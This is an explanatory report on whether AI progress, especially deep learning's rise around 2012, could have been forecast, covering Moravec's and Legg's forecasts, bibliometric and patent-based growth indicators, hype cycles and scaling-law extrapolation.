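Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, thought AI had made little progress because its programs had gained hardly any computing power. Moravec (1998) writes in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second).

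Until about 1990, improvements in hardware had given AI researchers cheaper computers instead of faster ones. In the 1970s a laboratory shared a large PDP-10 computer that ran at just under 1 MIPS. In the early 1980s many groups bought VAX machines, which ran at 1 MIPS and cost $100,000, and later in the decade a researcher could have a personal workstation of the same speed for $10,000. By 1990 a 1 MIPS home computer cost $1,000, and nobody needed anything cheaper. After that, the computers got faster, and AI programs had about 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

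Chess was an exception, because computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines. Chess programs improved from beginner to world champion over forty years, including the three decades in which Moravec thought the rest of the field had mostly stood still. This supports his explanation, but chess suits massive search unusually well, so faster machines might not have helped computer vision as much.

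Sevilla and colleagues' estimates of training compute are harder to reconcile with a freeze. Their doubling time of 21 months would multiply compute more than 100,000-fold in thirty years. But their early trend depends on a few notable learning systems, while Moravec described the machines that ordinary AI groups had. Some of these learning systems may also have run for much longer, or on better computers.

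John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and one of AI's founders, thought computers were already fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. He was almost certainly wrong about object recognition. Even with the methods of 2019, which could match AlexNet's performance with 44 times less compute than AlexNet used, a 1-MIPS computer would have taken over 300 years to train such a network.

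### Which of Moravec's forecasts came true?

To estimate how much computing power a human-like machine would need, Moravec started with the retina. He judged that a robot vision program would need 1,000 MIPS to match the retina, and that the whole brain is about 100,000 times as large. He multiplied the two to get 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second, and expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030.

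This was roughly right. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, can perform about 10¹⁴ operations a second and went on sale in 2025 for $2,000, or about $1,000 in 1998 money. (An operation on a graphics card is not quite the same as one of Moravec's instructions.) But his figure for the brain was very uncertain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls putting it at 10¹² in the early 1970s and 10¹³ in the mid-1980s before settling on 10¹⁴.

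He was also right about learning. He expected programs to learn more from examples as computers became more powerful. He thought manufacturers would train these programs on machines perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as their customers' machines, then sell copies. Companies now train language models in much the same way. But he did not name neural networks as the method, and his main example from speech recognition used the statistical tables of a Markov model.

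He had hoped that the hardware would be enough to produce a machine with human abilities in the 2020s, but it was not. Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's training compute implies that training it would have taken about 6,000 years on one computer of the kind he expected in homes, and about six years on one 1,000 times as powerful. He also got the order of progress partly wrong. He expected social interaction, walking and hand-eye coordination to be the last human skills that machines would match, but programs could hold fluent conversations well before robots could handle objects as well as people do.

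Timing would have been the main problem for anyone using his argument as an early warning. In 1998 he wrote that "spring thaw" had come. Computing power was growing again, but attendance at AI conferences was about to reach its lowest point, and AlexNet, the object recognition model, was still 14 years away.

### Kurzweil and Legg

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had worked on speech and character recognition, also extrapolated computing power. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he forecast that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that it would. He put the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure, and expected an affordable computer to match it in 2019, but affordable computers that year fell far short.

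In 1999, Kurzweil named neural networks, search and evolutionary algorithms as the three basic methods for building an intelligent machine. His judgment of neural networks proved better than that of most computer scientists at the time, but he did not say that they would overtake the alternatives.

In December 2009, Shane Legg wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that roughly human-level AGI was most likely to arrive in 2025. The mean of his forecast was 2028, and he gave a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. Legg was then working at the Gatsby Unit, a neuroscience research centre in London that Hinton had founded, and he co-founded the AI company DeepMind the following year.

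Legg thought that computing power would no longer be the obstacle and that the main question was whether researchers would find the right algorithms. He named four candidates to do the work of the brain's cortex. One was deep belief networks, which Hinton's group had pretrained layer by layer in 2006. The others were temporal graphical models, liquid computation models and slow feature analysis, none of which became a leading approach. He also mentioned a paper in which graphics cards trained deep belief networks about 100 times faster than ordinary processors. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) reports that Legg told a London audience that October to expect powerful algorithms related to deep belief networks by the early 2020s.

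Someone who read Legg's post in 2009 would have known about one of the right methods and the right hardware. But Carl Shulman asked in a comment how Legg could be 90% sure of an 18-year range when others with similar knowledge disagreed. Legg answered that he knew few people who followed theoretical neuroscience, were interested in how it might help to design an AGI, and also thought about the exponential growth of computing power. Those he had asked gave roughly similar dates, though he admitted that this group was probably biased.

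Legg's forecasts for the 2010s were less bold. In January 2010, he predicted in *The Teenies* that machine learning would become more important but stay mostly out of public view. He also expected serious, well-funded AGI projects to multiply from 2015, and OpenAI launched in December of that year. His forecast that the graphics-card market would collapse was badly wrong, and he softened it within weeks after readers objected. In the comments, he guessed that face recognition and machine translation would remain limited to uses where mistakes didn't matter much. He took deep networks seriously and expected AGI by about 2028, but he underestimated how much they would improve these familiar tasks within a decade.

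At the end of 2011 Legg kept his predicted dates and added that within eight years he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. By 2019 separate networks could do each of these. In 2022 DeepMind introduced Gato, a single network that played video games, captioned pictures and controlled a robot arm but did not process sound. In 2023 Legg still gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved*.

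### What insiders did, and what their neighbours did

Some researchers committed money and years of work to neural networks well before 2012. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) began a small programme under Hinton that brought together researchers still working on neural networks, including LeCun and Bengio. In December 2009 Hinton and two Microsoft speech researchers, Li Deng and Dong Yu, organised the workshop where the Toronto group presented its first speech results. Students from Toronto then went to Microsoft to try the method on the company's own data. In 2011 Andrew Ng, one of the Stanford researchers who had measured how much graphics cards speed up training, started the Google Brain project with Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado of Google.

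CIFAR's programme had the longest lead time, about eight years, but it was the weakest signal. Hinton had believed in neural networks since the 1970s and would probably have started such a programme whenever someone agreed to pay for it, so its start was little evidence of when progress would come. Microsoft's interest was better evidence, because Deng and Yu came from a field that used other methods and could compare the networks with good conventional systems.

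Companies' commitments to AI can also be misleading signs of progress. Xerox and Exxon were setting up AI groups when the 1984 panel discussed a possible winter. The panel could name very few expert systems with proven savings, whereas in Microsoft's case an observer could check the published error rates.

Researchers in computer vision were much harder to convince. The LeCun paper that a leading conference rejected described a convolutional network that labelled every pixel of a photograph with a category such as road, tree or building. LeCun and his colleagues reported record accuracy on two standard datasets and near-record accuracy on another, and said the network was about ten times faster than competing methods. LeCun wrote an angry open letter to the organisers, and a machine learning conference accepted the paper later in 2012. One rejection proves little, since reviewers often reject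 good papers. But these reviewers objected that a neural network gives no insight into how to design a vision system, and that objection would have applied however accurate the network was.

After the contest, several companies wanted to hire the winners. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever formed a company with no products, and in December 2012 they auctioned it from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe, where neural network researchers were holding their annual conference. Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind bid. Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million and sold the company to Google. The price reflected progress in object recognition that had already happened, but it gave anyone who heard about it an early sign of how much large companies would soon spend on deep learning.

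### Could any sign have produced agreement?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no sign will make people agree in advance that AGI is close. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. Three-quarters of those who sat alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when two other people, secretly working for the experimenters, ignored it. In Yudkowsky's view, a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

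Yudkowsky argued that experts can always find reasons to discount the evidence, not that there would be none. He added that even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge it. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and he flew two years later. Yudkowsky also described asking a conference panel to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. The panelists, who had been confident about which advances were far away, took a long time to answer.

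Computer vision before 2012 fits this argument well. Deep networks had already cut errors sharply in transcribing telephone calls and recognising small photographs, yet most vision researchers did not change their minds about them.

The response to AlexNet fits Yudkowsky's argument less well. Nearly all the ImageNet teams switched to neural networks within two years, because AlexNet had won a public contest with secret test labels by a margin too large to explain away. Such a contest can work like an alarm. This one came after object recognition had already improved, but early enough to alert anyone interested in later uses of deep learning. Yudkowsky could reply that this doesn't help if people need a warning of AGI itself.

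Katja Grace, who had written about the clash between surveys, replied in 2021 that people often respond to uncertain dangers without anything like a fire alarm, and that evidence and discussion can change minds gradually. A forecaster can also manage without general agreement if it is possible to tell whose forecasts have been accurate. This was hardly possible with the early surveys because their questions were about events decades away.

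The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to fix this. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's monthly surveys, which collect numerical forecasts from computer scientists, economists and other experts, alongside surveys of the public. In 2026 the institute reported that its median expert appears to underestimate AI progress, judging by recent benchmark results. Hanson's specialists, who saw no acceleration in 2012, erred in the same direction, though forecasts that are too low for benchmarks can still be right about AI's effects on the economy.

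A fixed correction to expert forecasts would not have worked, though. Herbert Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would soon be able to do any job in an organisation was much too optimistic.

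## Do publications, patents and money rise before the progress does?

Expert forecasts before 2012 depended heavily on who was surveyed and how the questions were worded. Records of papers, citations, patents and grants don't depend on anyone's opinion, and several groups have written programs that search them for growing fields. But these records measure how active researchers are, so they give early warning of progress only if activity grows before results improve, rather than in response to better results.

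### Bursts in word use

The simplest record is the titles of conference papers. A word's count jumps around from one conference to the next, so a rule such as "more than last time" would give constant false alarms. Kleinberg (2002), in *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams*, assumes instead that a word is always in one of two states. In the normal state it appears in its long-run share of titles, p₀. In a burst it appears in a larger share p₁, which he set at twice p₀ for conference titles. If r of a conference's d titles contain the word, the evidence for a burst is

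r × ln(p₁/p₀) + (d − r) × ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

The program applies a penalty of ln(n) for entering a burst, where n is the number of conferences in the record, and no penalty for leaving one. It looks for the sequence of states with the best total.

Suppose there are 50 conferences with 40 papers each, and a word normally appears in 5% of titles, or two per conference. If it starts appearing in four, each conference adds 0.83 to the evidence for a burst, and the program reports a burst only once the total exceeds ln(50) = 3.91. That takes five conferences, so with two conferences a year, the program reports the burst two years after the rise began. If the word jumps to six titles, two conferences are enough.

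Kleinberg ran the program on two series of theoretical computer science conferences from 1969 to 2001. "Learning" had a burst from 1987 to 1997, which began the year after Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularised backpropagation and ended 15 years before AlexNet. Theorists study many kinds of learning, so this is only loose evidence about neural networks, but a reader of the list in 2002 would have thought learning was a fashion that had passed. The burst for "quantum" began in 1996 and had not ended by 2001.

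Some bursts had nothing to do with research. "How" was popular for a while because theorists liked titles such as "How to construct random functions", and "data" was common in titles at database conferences while people still wrote "data base" as two words.

Anyone could have run this program on the titles of computer vision or machine learning papers in 2011. But they would have had to choose conferences where neural network researchers were publishing, and they would have got the answer a year or two late.

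### FUSE and the storm benchmark

In September 2011, a month after Microsoft's researchers reported their results on telephone speech, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began a much larger attempt called Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE). In the official announcement, *IARPA Launches New Program to Enable the Rapid Discovery of Emerging Technical Capabilities* (ODNI, 2011), the agency promised automated methods for spotting new technologies around the world from public information. It wanted the software to nominate areas that analysts had not thought of and to give the evidence for each one.

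FUSE ran until 2017 and aimed to forecast two to five years ahead, using scientific papers and patents in English and Chinese. Its founding manager, Dewey Murdick, later co-wrote *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020), which reports that the main problem was deciding how to measure success. FUSE's researchers tried comparing their rankings with experts' opinions and with how often people later used a technical term. Small numbers distorted the growth rates, since a topic that goes from two papers to six has tripled. Information from the future also leaked into the researchers' training data.

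They eventually borrowed a benchmark from weather forecasting. When forecasters predict a major storm three days ahead, they are right about one time in three, and they miss about half of the storms that do come. For every two storms, that means one hit, two false alarms and one miss. The critical success index is

hits / (hits + false alarms + misses) = 1 / (1 + 2 + 1) = 25%

FUSE adopted 25% as the score that a forecast of research growth should reach.

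### Scoring research communities

Klavans and his colleagues applied this benchmark to nearly all of science. A program sorted 38.7 million papers published between 1996 and 2017 into 91,726 "research communities" by how they cite one another. The researchers then tried to predict which communities would grow exceptionally over the next three years, which they defined as a community's share of all published papers growing by at least 8% a year from its highest share so far. That compounds to 26% over three years, which is fast for a research topic but slow compared with the ImageNet contest, where the number of teams grew sixfold in two years.

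They tested ten indicators and kept four:

- how recently the community's share of papers was at its highest,
- how young its papers are,
- whether its papers have begun to cite newer work than before,
- how many of its papers appear in the 250 leading journals.

Each indicator counts in standard deviations above or below the average community, and a weighted sum gives the score. The highest-scoring computing community of 2014 was software-defined networks, a way of controlling computer networks by program:

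0.292 × 3.47 + 0.473 × 5.03 + 0.100 × 0.54 + 0.113 × 3.12 = 3.80

Nearly 90% of this score comes from the first two terms, which measure whether the community is already growing. The community kept growing, by 46% a year.

The table shows how the forecasts made in 2014 turned out for some of the nine fields and for one discipline within computing. It covers communities with at least 20 papers a year. Precision is the share of forecasts that came true, and recall is the share of growing communities that the method identified.

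| Field | Communities | Share that grew exceptionally | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 3,261 | 5.3% | 42.9% | 64.5% |
| Computer vision and language (part of computing) | 522 | 8.2% | 50.8% | 76.7% |
| Medicine | 5,466 | 2.1% | 35.4% | 51.3% |
| Sustainability | 3,618 | 3.7% | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Law, politics and economics | 4,473 | 3.5% | 19.7% | 29.7% |

Picking computing communities at random would have been right 5.3% of the time, so the method did about eight times better than chance. Six of the nine fields met the storm benchmark.

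The test was somewhat easier than a real forecast. The researchers set the number of forecasts at one and a half times the number of communities that went on to grow, which nobody could have known in 2014. They also fitted the weights to forecasts from 2013 and 2014, then tested them on 2014. This overlap probably matters little, because four weights can hardly overfit more than 160,000 cases.

### Would the score have picked out deep learning?

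Neural networks are absent from the ten highest-scoring computing communities of 2014, two years after AlexNet. The ten include the internet of things, malware on mobile phones, wireless charging for electric cars and detecting events from Twitter posts. Eight of them did grow exceptionally, so the list was accurate, but it left out the most important development in computing. The method made about 258 forecasts for computing that year, and some of the lower-ranked ones may well have concerned neural networks.

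By 2018, the ten highest-scoring research communities in computer vision and language included convolutional networks, with 4,238 papers that year, and generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them apart from real ones. Others worked on tasks such as image captioning, for which researchers by then mostly used neural networks.

The number of papers in this discipline also grew quickly only after the breakthrough in object recognition. Between 2014 and 2017, 8% of its communities had exceptional growth, compared with about 4% across all fields.

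The score is especially poor at predicting revivals. Among communities whose share of papers was at its highest yet in 2013, 18% went on to grow exceptionally. Among those more than five years past their highest share, only four of 13,150 did. Some of this gap follows from the definition, since a community that has shrunk must regain its old size before any growth counts. Neural networks as a whole had been out of fashion for about a decade by 2009. A forecaster using the score would have had the best chance with a small, young community around Hinton's 2006 work on pretraining, if it already had 20 papers a year.

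Running the method on the papers of 2009 would not check this if the communities were built from today's records. The newer of the two models that Klavans and colleagues built used 39 million citations from later papers to place the papers of 2010. A model like that could group work on speech, digits and traffic signs because deep learning researchers cited it together after 2012. In 2009 the same papers might have belonged to separate communities, each too small to notice.

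Nobody could have made such a forecast at the time, either. The citation records existed, but according to Klavans and colleagues, nobody clustered millions of papers by their citations until 2012. They also think the method works best three or four years ahead, because research topics change too much over longer periods. Even with the right software, the earliest useful warning would have come in about 2008.

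### From backtests to real forecasts

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) put the method into regular use. In *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021) applied it to 104.9 million papers, including many in Chinese, which they divided into 126,915 clusters. They forecast that 2,000 clusters would show extreme growth between May 2020 and May 2023. Of the 600 large clusters about AI, they expected 161 to grow that fast.

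They tested this kind of forecast on three earlier periods between 2014 and 2019. The average critical success index was 17%, below the storm benchmark. For AI clusters it averaged 19% but ranged from 8% to 43%, mainly because the clustering program is partly random and drew the boundaries of AI differently each time.

The method did worse in real use than in the backtests. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) runs a public map of these clusters. Its *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* reports that only about 10% of the clusters the method flagged grew as predicted. This share is the method's precision, which the critical success index cannot exceed, so the index was at most about 10%, well below the 17% in the backtests. This evidence against the method is credible because it comes from the organisation that had adopted it.

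ETO has replaced the four indicators with a neural network that uses 141, including trends in publication counts, the share of preprints and the number of countries involved. It trained the network on forecasts for 2015 to 2022. The latest forecasts use data to the end of 2025 and cover 2026 to 2028. The flagged clusters include AI agents in space exploration and models that control robots using images and language. ETO says the network flags about 5% of all clusters.

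ETO reports that its network made "huge gains" over the old method in tests on clusters held back from training. But the test clusters came from the same years as the training clusters. If something unusual lifted a whole group of topics in those years, as deep learning did, the network could learn that from one set of clusters and do well on the other. A harder test would train the network on forecasts up to 2018, say, and score it on later ones.

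Adding more indicators doesn't make a topic easier to define. CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* warns that clusters of citations do not correspond neatly to specific subjects, and that keyword searches become outdated. For example, nobody in 2011 could have searched for "generative adversarial networks", because the term was introduced in 2014.

All these systems predict more papers, which is not the same as better results. *Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research* starts from similar clusters and signs, such as recent growth and the age of the work that papers cite, but has the more useful aim of predicting new treatments. The equivalent for computer vision would have been a forecast of falling error rates.

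### What patents can predict

Patent research comes closer to this because it has tried to predict how fast technologies improve. Direct measurements of improvement over long periods are rare, but an earlier MIT project had collected them for 30 technologies. Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020) used these measurements in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* to look for features of patents that went with faster improvement.

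The best predictor was centrality, a measure of a patent's importance in the citation network. One way to measure it is to count the citation chains that run through a patent. If a patent cites three earlier ones and four later ones cite it, twelve short chains pass through it. Technologies whose patents built on more central inventions tended to improve faster, and the centrality of those earlier inventions accounted for 64% of the variation in improvement rates. The figure reflects more than a good fit to known cases, because the researchers repeatedly left out some technologies and predicted their rates from the rest.

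Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, extended this to 1,757 areas of technology, which cover nearly all US patents. Most of these areas had no long-term measurements of performance, so they estimated each area's rate of improvement from the centrality of its patents.

MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* reports that, in the published version of the study, the number of patents in an area was not a strong sign of faster improvement. Estimated rates of improvement ranged from 2% a year for removing hair and wrinkles to 216% a year for a type of system for exchanging information. More than 80% of the areas improved by less than 25% a year, and those predicted to improve faster than computer chips were mostly software.

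The method has also been tested least on software. Singh told MIT News that people have rarely, if ever, measured software performance over the long term, so the fastest estimated rates are extrapolations from other kinds of technology.

For deep learning, the bigger problem is that the method gives each area one yearly rate of improvement. The ImageNet error fell much faster from 2012 on than before. A single rate could match either period or fall between the two, but it could not predict the change. An analyst in 2011 could have downloaded the patents, but the method for analyzing them did not exist until 2020.

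### Were the key papers sleeping beauties?

If a field's growth comes too late to signal progress, perhaps its neglected papers are a better place to look for early signs. A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that hardly anyone cites for years and then suddenly attracts a lot of attention. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (Ke and colleagues, 2015) credits the term to Anthony van Raan, who measured how long a paper slept, how many citations a year it received while asleep, and how many it received in the four years after it woke.

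Such papers are often about practical applications. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) cites an earlier finding that this was true of more than half of those in physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science.

The best-known neural network papers don't fit the pattern of early neglect well. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams's 1986 paper made backpropagation popular at once, and LeCun's digit readers were in commercial use within a decade. Researchers used this work and then lost interest in it. Linnainmaa's little-noticed 1970 thesis on the backward calculation and Hochreiter's 1991 thesis on vanishing gradients are better candidates, but confirming either would require yearly citation counts.

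A forecaster in 2011 could have listed neglected papers but could not have known which would later gain recognition. Ke and colleagues say that current citation models cannot predict delayed recognition because they all assume that a paper gathers citations early or never. Van Raan's *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) adds that the chance of an almost uncited paper gaining recognition falls steeply the longer it has been neglected. If that chance fell with the square of the time, for example, a paper neglected for 20 years would be a quarter as likely to gain recognition as one neglected for ten. On that evidence, a forecaster in 2011 would have had little reason to expect an old, forgotten neural network paper to gain recognition.

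### Money and hiring

Rahkovsky and colleagues concluded that six large public funders picked fast-growing areas of AI only slightly more often than chance, even though researchers need money before they can do the work. They compared the funders using the grants that AI papers acknowledge. About 27% of all AI research clusters were forecast to have extreme growth. Among the clusters that each funder supported more than its own median, the share ranged from 22% for the European Commission to 36% for the European Research Council, with 35% for the US National Science Foundation.

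This is weak evidence, because it compares the grants with forecasts that mostly turned out wrong. Acknowledgements also record funding late, since they appear only when the paper does, and only 18 million of the 104.9 million papers acknowledged any funder. Announcements of new grants would have been a better source in 2011, but a forecaster would still have had to know which grants mattered, and CIFAR's programme for neural networks was small.

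Investment in AI was clearly a misleading sign in the 1980s, when companies and governments spent heavily on expert systems shortly before the collapse. With deep learning, the large investments came after the progress, starting with the auction of Hinton's company in December 2012. Some of the spending that made AlexNet possible came earlier, but it went into graphics cards for gamers and into CUDA, which someone tracking investment in AI would have missed.

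Hiring was easier to track, because papers list their authors' employers. In 2018 Alphabet, Google's parent, published more papers than any university in three of the ten fastest-rising research communities in computer vision and language, and Microsoft did in a fourth. That was six years too late to be an early sign, but in 2011 anyone could have seen that Microsoft employees were publishing work on deep networks with a Toronto student. Companies working with universities would have been a misleading sign in 1980, when DEC and Carnegie Mellon were working together on XCON. The Microsoft papers were different because they reported error rates on a standard test.

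### Does the hype cycle describe what happened?

In the consultancy Gartner's popular "hype cycle", expectations for a technology rise quickly to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climb slowly to a plateau as people learn what the technology is good for. If this pattern were reliable, an observer in 2010 could have placed neural networks in the trough and expected them to recover.

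AI as a whole roughly fits the curve, since printed mentions and conference attendance rose in the 1980s, fell, and later recovered. Neural networks fit it less well, because they had two peaks and two troughs before 2012 and the curve has only one trough. Enthusiasm faded for perceptrons in the 1960s and for backpropagation in the 1990s. Expert systems fell into the trough and did not recover under that name.

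Machine translation is a harder case because it fits the full cycle only if two different approaches count as one technology. It lost most of its American funding in the 1960s, when systems relied on hand-written rules, and became successful decades later with systems that learned from statistics. If the approaches are counted separately, the first never recovered and the second did well without the same collapse.

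The curve also has no fixed timescale. Neural networks were out of favour in both 1975 and 2005, and an observer using the curve could have predicted a recovery in either year. The recovery after 1975 took about a decade to arrive and ended in another slump. To tell the two troughs apart, an observer would have needed evidence about the technology itself, such as what larger networks could do and how much it cost to train them.

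## Which technical signs have been proposed as early warnings?

Researchers have proposed several early signs based on the technology itself rather than on counts of papers and grants, such as an error rate that keeps falling as a program gets more data, or a crude first machine that barely works. Most of these proposals date from after 2012, but some of the evidence behind them is much older.

### Learning curves

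In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft wanted a better grammar checker. They first tried training existing algorithms on much more text, rather than looking for better ones. The task was to fill in a missing word in a sentence by choosing between words that people confuse, such as "principal" and "principle". Nobody had to label the training examples, because well-edited text already contains the right word.

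Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, trained four simple disambiguation programs on up to one billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in text and was still rising at one billion words, so none of the programs had been close to its limit at one million, the usual size at the time. Banko and Brill suggested that the field should put more effort into collecting data and less into comparing methods on small collections.

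Accuracy cannot rise by the same amount forever. For "among" and "between", the error fell from 18.2% with a million words to 9.8% with a billion, or 2.8 percentage points per tenfold increase. At that rate it would reach zero after another three and a half tenfold increases, and would then have to become negative. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, read Banko and Brill's curves as a power law instead:

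error = α × mᵝ

Here m is the number of training examples, α is a constant that depends on the problem, and β is a negative number that sets how steeply the error falls. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in data multiplies the error by the same factor. For "among" and "between" that factor is about 0.81, so a further increase in data of roughly 3,200 times would reduce the error to about 4.8%.

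Some of this was familiar to specialists before 2012. By 1992 theorists had predicted power laws with exponents (β) of −0.5, −1 or −2, depending on their assumptions. Similarly, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, drawing on speech recognition and translation, that memorising is a good policy for a program with a lot of training data. However, *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, a reply to Banko and Brill, reports that even a billion words of text did not give a stable estimate of how common some words are.

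An observer in 2009 could therefore have known that simple language programs kept improving with more text. Extending this to neural networks and photographs would have gone beyond the evidence. Halevy and his colleagues at Google were describing huge tables of short word sequences, and when Hestness's group reviewed earlier measurements in 2017, it cited none for deep networks from before 2016.

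### Extrapolating a curve

Hestness's group, at the Chinese company Baidu, trained strong networks for several tasks on a growing share of a dataset, roughly doubling the share each time. They searched for the best network size at every step, and the experiments used about 50 years of GPU time in total. The error followed a power law on every task, but the slopes (β) differed greatly. Halving the error takes 2^(1/|β|) times as much data, which gives the last column of the table.

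| Task | Measure | β | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Top-5 error | −0.488 | 4 times as much |
| ImageNet | Error of the single best guess | −0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | Character error | −0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation | Error per word or word fragment | −0.128 | 225 times |
| Predicting the next word | Loss | −0.0656 | About 39,000 times |

(The loss measures how little probability, on average, the network gave to the word that actually came next.)

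Suppose a network has a top-5 error of 40% after learning from 100 photographs in each category, and 28.5% after learning from 200. Then

β = ln(28.5 / 40) / ln(200 / 100) = −0.489

The ImageNet contest of 2012 supplied about 1,281 training photographs per category, or 12.81 times as many as 100. The forecast for the full set is therefore

40% × 12.81^(−0.489) = 11.5%

Small measurement errors would change the forecast. If the two results had been 39.5% and 29%, it would be 12.7%, and with 40.5% and 28% it would be 10.4%.

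For five photographs per category, the same formula gives an error of 173%, which is impossible, so the power law has to break down when data is scarce. Hestness and colleagues found that networks with fewer than about 25 photographs per category did hardly better than guessing. A researcher who went from five to ten would have seen almost no improvement and might have concluded that more data was useless. The curve is flat in this range, where a warning would be most valuable. With large datasets, wrong labels and ambiguous pictures keep the error from falling below a certain level, however much data is added.

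Phone-search experiments by Dahl and his colleagues before AlexNet give two points on such a curve. Doubling the labelled speech cut the share of sentences with mistakes from 30.4% to 28.3%, which makes β about −0.10. On that curve, halving the error would have taken roughly 800 times as much speech. This forecast would have been too pessimistic because it leaves out improvements in the networks.

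Hestness and colleagues found that better network designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. If this were always true, researchers could compare designs using only small datasets. But Gundlach and colleagues later found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. A forecaster who extrapolates one design's curve can therefore miss another design that is about to overtake it.

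Later work also considered the size of the network. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) predicts error from the amount of data and the number of weights together. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which found that the loss followed a separate power law for the number of weights, the amount of text and the training compute, falling as each increased. The exponent for compute was about −0.05, so ten times as much compute reduced the loss by about 11%. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 a few months later, and its loss stayed close to the predicted line. The exact shape of such curves is less settled. Among the studies reviewed in *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets* (2023), some fit a power law, one finds that accuracy grows with the logarithm of the amount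 of data, and another joins two different curves.

A learning curve is good evidence that progress will continue if someone pays for more data and computing, which is what a forecaster at the end of 2012 most needed to know. It is less useful for predicting which tasks a program will be able to do. For example, nobody can tell from an 11% lower loss whether a language model will start to solve algebra problems.

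### A missing complement arrives

In *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (2016), the business strategy researchers Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor examine why some new technologies replace old ones within a few years while others take decades. They argue that the pace depends on the new technology's quality, on whether the complements it needs are available, and on whether the old technology is still improving. High-definition television sets, for example, were of little use until broadcasters filmed and transmitted in high definition.

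| | Old technology has little room to improve | Old technology can still improve a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Complements are ready** | Fast replacement | Long coexistence |
| **Complements are missing** | Little change, then fast replacement | Slowest replacement |

Adner and Kapoor tested this on ten technology changes between 1972 and 2009 in the machines that use light to print circuits onto chips. A better machine was of little use to a chipmaker without suitable masks and light-sensitive coatings. The ten cases fitted their predictions well, but all come from one industry.

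Computer vision seems to fit the pattern of little change followed by fast replacement. In 2009 neural networks gained two complements, a large labelled dataset and affordable graphics cards, and by 2014 the networks had replaced hand-designed features in almost all entries to the ImageNet competition. Wissner-Gross makes a simpler version of this argument, that advances tend to follow datasets by about three years.

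This sign was visible about three years ahead, but to interpret it, an observer had to know which complements were missing and how much of each was enough, and nobody knew that before AlexNet. The observer also had to judge how much hand-designed features could still improve. Results on PASCAL VOC had levelled off, which suggested little room for improvement, but the winning ImageNet error was still falling. Someone who trusted the ImageNet figures would have expected the two approaches to coexist for years.

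### A crude first version

Korzekwa (2022) argues in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* that the first version of an important technology is almost always of little practical use. His examples include the first laser, which did not make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication; the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which took a day to send a message of a few hundred characters and failed after three weeks; and the first non-stop transatlantic flight, which ended in a crash landing in Ireland. He attributes this pattern to engineers sacrificing everything else to reach a milestone. For example, a plane that has to cross an ocean needs range, so its designers give up cargo.

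Korzekwa, who noticed the pattern while working at AI Impacts, adds that improvement then tends to be fast. The brightest artificial light doubled in intensity about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, but about every six months for at least 15 years after the laser appeared in 1960. Surgeons were using lasers on eyes within 18 months of the first laser. On this view, someone who wants early warning should pay attention to machines that work at all, even if they are useless.

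He also describes two things that tend to come before a major advance. The first is a run of smaller advances, often after a long stagnation. Before the laser, for example, engineers had developed electrical discharge lamps and a very bright flash set off by explosives. The second is disagreement among experts. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work, and confusion about penicillin's properties delayed its development by about ten years.

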